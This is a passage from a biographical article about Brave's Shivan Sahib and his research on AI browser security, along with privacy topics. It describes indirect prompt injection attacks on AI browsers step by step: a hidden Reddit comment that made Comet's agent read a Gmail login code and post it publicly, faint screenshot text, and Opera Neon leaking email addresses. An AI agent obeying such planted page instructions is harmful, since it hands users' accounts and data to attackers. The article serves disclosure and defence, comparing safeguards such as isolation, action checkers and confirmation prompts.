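- The browser's maker must explain publicly how the signal works and what it is meant to do.
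- A maker that provides the setting is not liable if a website illegally ignores the signal.

The law does not require the setting to be on by default, so people who never look for it may gain nothing. Brave already sends the signal, so the law requires little of the company. But Brave's support was not purely self-interested, because the law forces Chrome to match one of the features that set Brave apart.

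### Acting head of security

In 2025, Sahib took on much more security work in addition to privacy. One of its main themes was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a browser's AI assistant. In *2025 Wrapped*, he wrote that he was "effectively" Brave's acting chief information security officer while his manager, who holds the post, was on leave. That executive is responsible for protecting the company's systems and data. Sahib's wording suggests that he did the job without formally taking the title, and he does not say for how long.

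## How he came to work on AI browser security

Sahib's work on AI browsers began with Brave's plan to build one. In 2025 the company was turning Leo, its assistant for summarising pages and answering questions, into an agent that could carry out tasks such as booking a flight. Brave's engineers compared their design with existing products, including Nanobrowser and Perplexity's Comet. They found that a stranger could take control of Comet's assistant through a comment on a web page.

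Artem Chaikin, a senior mobile security engineer at Brave, did the vulnerability research, and he and Sahib wrote up the results together in *Agentic Browser Security*. They divided the work the same way for two later posts. Sahib therefore shares credit for the explanation and recommendations, but not for the technical discoveries.

### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction on the page as though the user had typed it. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a page, a PDF or a social media comment and waits for someone to ask an assistant to read it. The text can be invisible to people, such as white letters on a white background.

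Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which normally stops one website from reading another's data. If someone has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's code cannot read the bank's page. But the policy restricts websites, and an AI agent acts as the user, with the user's logins. It can read the bank's page and type what it finds into the attacker's page. The user could legitimately take each of these steps, so the policy does not block them.

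Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this with a Reddit comment that hid instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user pressed Comet's button to summarise the page. Without further action from the user, Comet looked up their email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, opened their Gmail to read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. Anyone who saw the reply in time could take over the Perplexity account.

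The attack worked only if the user was already logged in to Gmail, as many people are. It was a demonstration, and Chaikin and Sahib reported no real victims.

Brave followed responsible disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately and giving the maker time to fix it before publishing:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Brave finds the flaw and reports it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first fix |
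| 28 July | Brave finds the fix incomplete and sends more details |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
| 13 August | Brave's last test suggests that the flaw is closed |
| 20 August | Brave publishes |

Further testing after publication showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack. Brave reported the problem again and added a note to its post. Brave had published the method believing it no longer worked, so for a time attackers could read about a weakness that Perplexity had not fully fixed.

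Three more disclosures followed in October. Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that Comet would also obey text in a screenshot that was too faint for a person to notice. Fellou, another AI browser, resisted hidden text but obeyed visible text on an attacker's page when the user only asked it to open the page. Chaikin and Sahib did not say whether either company had fixed its flaw. Their *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon* then described how invisible text could make Opera's AI browser send a user's email address to an attacker. Opera had rejected the report by mistake, but it fixed the flaw the same day its staff noticed the error. It rated the risk as low because of security features built into Neon. It added that its engineers could make the attack work only 10% of the time, and that the victim had to visit a particular page and then give the right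 command. Even at that rate, the attack could affect many people if the text were on a page that thousands asked Neon to summarize.

### Four safeguards and Brave's own agent

In the August post, Chaikin and Sahib proposed four safeguards:

1. **Separate the user's words from the page's.** The browser knows which text the user typed, and should treat everything else as untrusted when it sends both to the company's servers.
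2. **Check each action against the request.** If the user asked for a summary, opening their email does not match.
3. **Ask before sensitive steps.** The agent should always get the user's confirmation immediately before it sends an email, for instance.
4. **Isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing.** The agent should have only the permissions that the task needs, and users should not be able to start it by accident.

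Isolation would have been the most dependable defence in the Reddit demonstration, because an assistant without access to Gmail cannot read a login code there, however convincing the planted instruction is.

Brave released its own agent in December 2025, at first only in Nightly, its test version. The agent runs in a separate browser profile with its own cookies and logins, so it cannot use the accounts open in the user's main profile. A second model, the "alignment checker", compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's request. It does not see the web page directly, which makes it harder for an attacker to send the checker instructions. The agent also cannot open the browser's settings, unencrypted pages or sites listed as dangerous. Brave doubled its usual rewards for reporting security flaws in the feature.

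Brave admits that these defences can fail. The checker reads the first model's output, which a malicious page can influence. Brave applied the confirmation rule less strictly than Chaikin and Sahib had proposed. They wanted a prompt before every email, but Brave's agent asks only when the checker flags an action as risky, because, the company says, people who see too many warnings learn to click through them. If an attack fools the checker, the agent may not ask the user either.

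The separate profile also has a practical drawback. It starts without any logins, so the user must log in to a shop there before the agent can order groceries. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data remain after the session ends. A later attack could therefore reach any account the user has added.

In May 2026 Brave extended the feature from Nightly to all versions of the browser. It was still an early test, and users had to turn it on in the experimental settings.

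### Can anyone build a safe agent?

In *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post named after Brave's, Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the safeguards would work. Willison, a programmer who had been writing about prompt injection for nearly three years, objected that separating trusted from untrusted text is the whole problem. A model receives both as one stream, and despite many attempts, nobody had shown a convincing way to make it distinguish them. He strongly expected that the idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". He also suggested that Brave was poorly placed to criticize others, since it was building an agent too.

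Sahib conceded much of this in a reply on Hacker News, agreeing that once a model has read untrusted text, nobody can assume its output is safe. His proposal concerned an earlier stage, when the browser still knows where each piece of text came from and can pass the user's request alone to a checker. The post had said that the browser should separate the user's request from untrusted text when sending both to the "model". Sahib said "model" should have been "backend", meaning the company's servers, and Brave corrected the post.

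He also argued that a defence stopping 90% of easy attacks is worth having if it is not the only one. Other commenters replied that such percentages mean little in security, because an attacker can keep trying until one text gets through and then use it on everyone.

Willison preferred CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before it sees any untrusted text. A second model can extract facts from a page but cannot take actions. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks uses of the data that break fixed rules. An instruction planted in a page can still corrupt an extracted fact, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

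Sahib said that Brave was looking into the paper, but that its approach would be challenging to implement. He did not explain why, but one likely difficulty is that a browser agent often has to read a page before it can choose its next step. Brave's December design does not follow CaMeL, because its main model still reads the page before choosing an action. Willison's objection therefore applies to the checker, but much less to the separate profile, which limits the damage even when the model does what the attacker wants.

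Two researchers at the University of Washington tested how much damage a successful injection could do in seven AI browsers, including Brave with Leo. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, ran their experiments in January and February 2026. They built harmless websites and asked each assistant to read or act on them:

| Could the assistant... | Brave Leo | ChatGPT Atlas (agent mode) | Perplexity Comet |
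|---|---|---|---|
| read another site's content embedded in the page? | No | Yes | Yes |
| read what the user had typed into the page? | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| type into the page when the user asked? | No | Yes | Yes, except passwords |
| type into the page when the page asked? | No | Yes | No |

The researchers used these abilities in OpenAI's Atlas browser to steal data from one site for another. Comet had the access needed for such a theft, but it refused their simple injection. They warned that a more sophisticated injection might work.

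In their advice to users, Roesner and Kohlbrenner grouped Brave with Microsoft Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. This is a good result for Leo, but it is little evidence about the security of Brave's agent, because the researchers tested the stable version of each browser and the agent then existed only in Nightly. The version of Leo they tested was safer largely because it could not do much. They also recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now.

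### Comet and the addresses people visit

Sahib also investigated Comet on his own, this time for privacy. He did the kind of work he had called privacy red teaming, but on another company's product. In a blog post from about October 2025, he reported that Comet sent Perplexity the address of every page a user visited, and that he could not find a way to stop it.

He turned off every option in Comet's privacy and security settings and cleared the browsing data. Then he typed the address of his own website into a new tab while Proxyman recorded the browser's network traffic. Proxyman recorded a request to Perplexity's autosuggest service that contained the address. He had not asked the assistant anything, and turning it off made no difference. He repeated the test on a newer version of Comet on 27 June 2026 and got the same result.

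His recording proves that Comet sent the address, but it cannot show what Perplexity did with it, such as how long the company stored it. His headline says that Comet leaks the user's "entire browsing history", but the test he described covers only pages as the user opens them and does not show Comet uploading previously stored history.

In the post, Sahib called Comet's security terrible, but he was pleased that the browser blocks ads with Brave's open-source engine and filter lists. He said it had taken several exchanges with Perplexity's lawyers to get the credit that the licence requires.

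Perplexity does not appear to have replied to the post publicly. In November 2025 it added a panel of privacy controls to Comet's home page. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls* (2025) describes a system that keeps credentials and similar data on the device and sends only "minimal context" to Perplexity when needed. That description is hard to reconcile with what Sahib recorded the following June, unless Perplexity considers the address of each page to be minimal context.

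On 27 November 2026, Californians Sean Libiran and Megan Martin filed a proposed class action with very similar allegations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Perplexity Comet Browser Class Action Over Browsing URLs* (2026), they say they turned off Comet's access to their browsing history and never opened the assistant while browsing. They allege that Comet still sent Perplexity the full address of each page, along with identifiers for the device and the visitor. They name the same autosuggest service that Sahib found. They suggest that Comet sent the addresses to prepare prompts such as "Summarize this article" for the assistant's side panel, and argue that this cannot justify sending them while the panel is closed.

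A full web address can reveal a lot because it may include search terms. Libiran says he used Comet for online banking and to look up medical symptoms, and Martin researched child custody proceedings. Faisal (2026) reported in *Perplexity Sued Over Comet Browser 'Sending Browsing History' After Users Opted Out* that they want the court to stop the transfers, order Perplexity to delete the data and award damages. Perplexity had not responded publicly by 29 November, and no court has tested the claims.

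Neither Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the complaint nor Faisal's report mentions Sahib. Nothing public shows that the complaint cites him or that his post led to the case. If the plaintiffs' lawyers did their own tests, the matching technical detail makes both his post and the complaint more credible, but they could also have started from his post, which had been online for about a year.

### How much influence did the disclosures have?

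On his page *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Sahib claims that the work shaped the 2025 debate about AI browsers. He also says that OpenAI implemented several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas, which it launched in October 2025.

His page lists coverage of the work by TechCrunch, NBC News, CNET and others, and Willison wrote about both the August post and the October follow-up. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite the Comet post as one of several demonstrations that prompt injection works on AI browsers. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) mentioned Brave's research in an article about OpenAI's statement that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Researchers had already described indirect prompt injection by 2023. Brave's contribution was to show, on a product that people were already using, that a request for a summary could lead to someone losing an account.

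The claim about OpenAI is much harder to support. OpenAI describes three relevant controls in Atlas: users can run the agent logged out, the agent asks for confirmation before steps such as a purchase, and "Watch Mode" requires the user to keep the tab open and watch on sensitive sites. Logged-out mode resembles Brave's advice on isolation, and the other two resemble its advice on sensitive steps, but OpenAI's description does not credit Brave.

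The timing also allows another explanation. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) complained that OpenAI's launch announcement mostly referred readers to a July safety document for an earlier agent. OpenAI was therefore already working on the problem before Brave published anything about Comet. Sahib may know of private conversations that support his claim, but he does not cite any.

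Companies can easily arrive at similar designs. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) announced that Google's browser would use a separate model to vet each action without seeing unfiltered web content, much like Brave's checker. Parker credits CaMeL and an earlier two-model design as partial inspiration and does not mention Brave.

The reports most clearly influenced the companies that received them. Perplexity changed Comet after Brave contacted it, though the first fixes fell short, and Opera says it fixed Neon because of the report it received.

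Brave also had a commercial reason to look for flaws in rival browsers and publicise them. It competes with every company whose browser it criticised, and it was preparing to launch its own agent with safety as a selling point. The findings do not depend on Brave's good faith, since Opera reproduced the attack on Neon and Perplexity acknowledged the first flaw in Comet. It is sensible to be more cautious about general statements on which browsers are safe, including Brave's statements about its own.

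### Who should own AI safety?

Drawing on this work, Sahib argued in a keynote to privacy leaders on 25 March 2026 that AI safety "doesn't really have an owner" inside companies. He called this both a risk and an opportunity, and advised chief privacy officers to take charge of AI safety or share responsibility for it.

His examples were mostly about how companies use AI. Samsung had banned ChatGPT after a leak of its source code, and the research firm Gartner had advised blocking all agentic browsers. He saw a large overlap with privacy work, because both require a company to know what data it has and where that data goes. He said a privacy team that understands this can also approve useful tools after a review, such as Amazon's Bedrock service for running AI models.

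The slides include no survey showing that AI safety lacks an owner at most companies. Sharing the job also looks more realistic than owning it, at least for prompt injection. A privacy officer can ask why an assistant needs access to email, but it took a security engineer to find the flaw in Comet. Sahib was responsible for both privacy and security teams at Brave.
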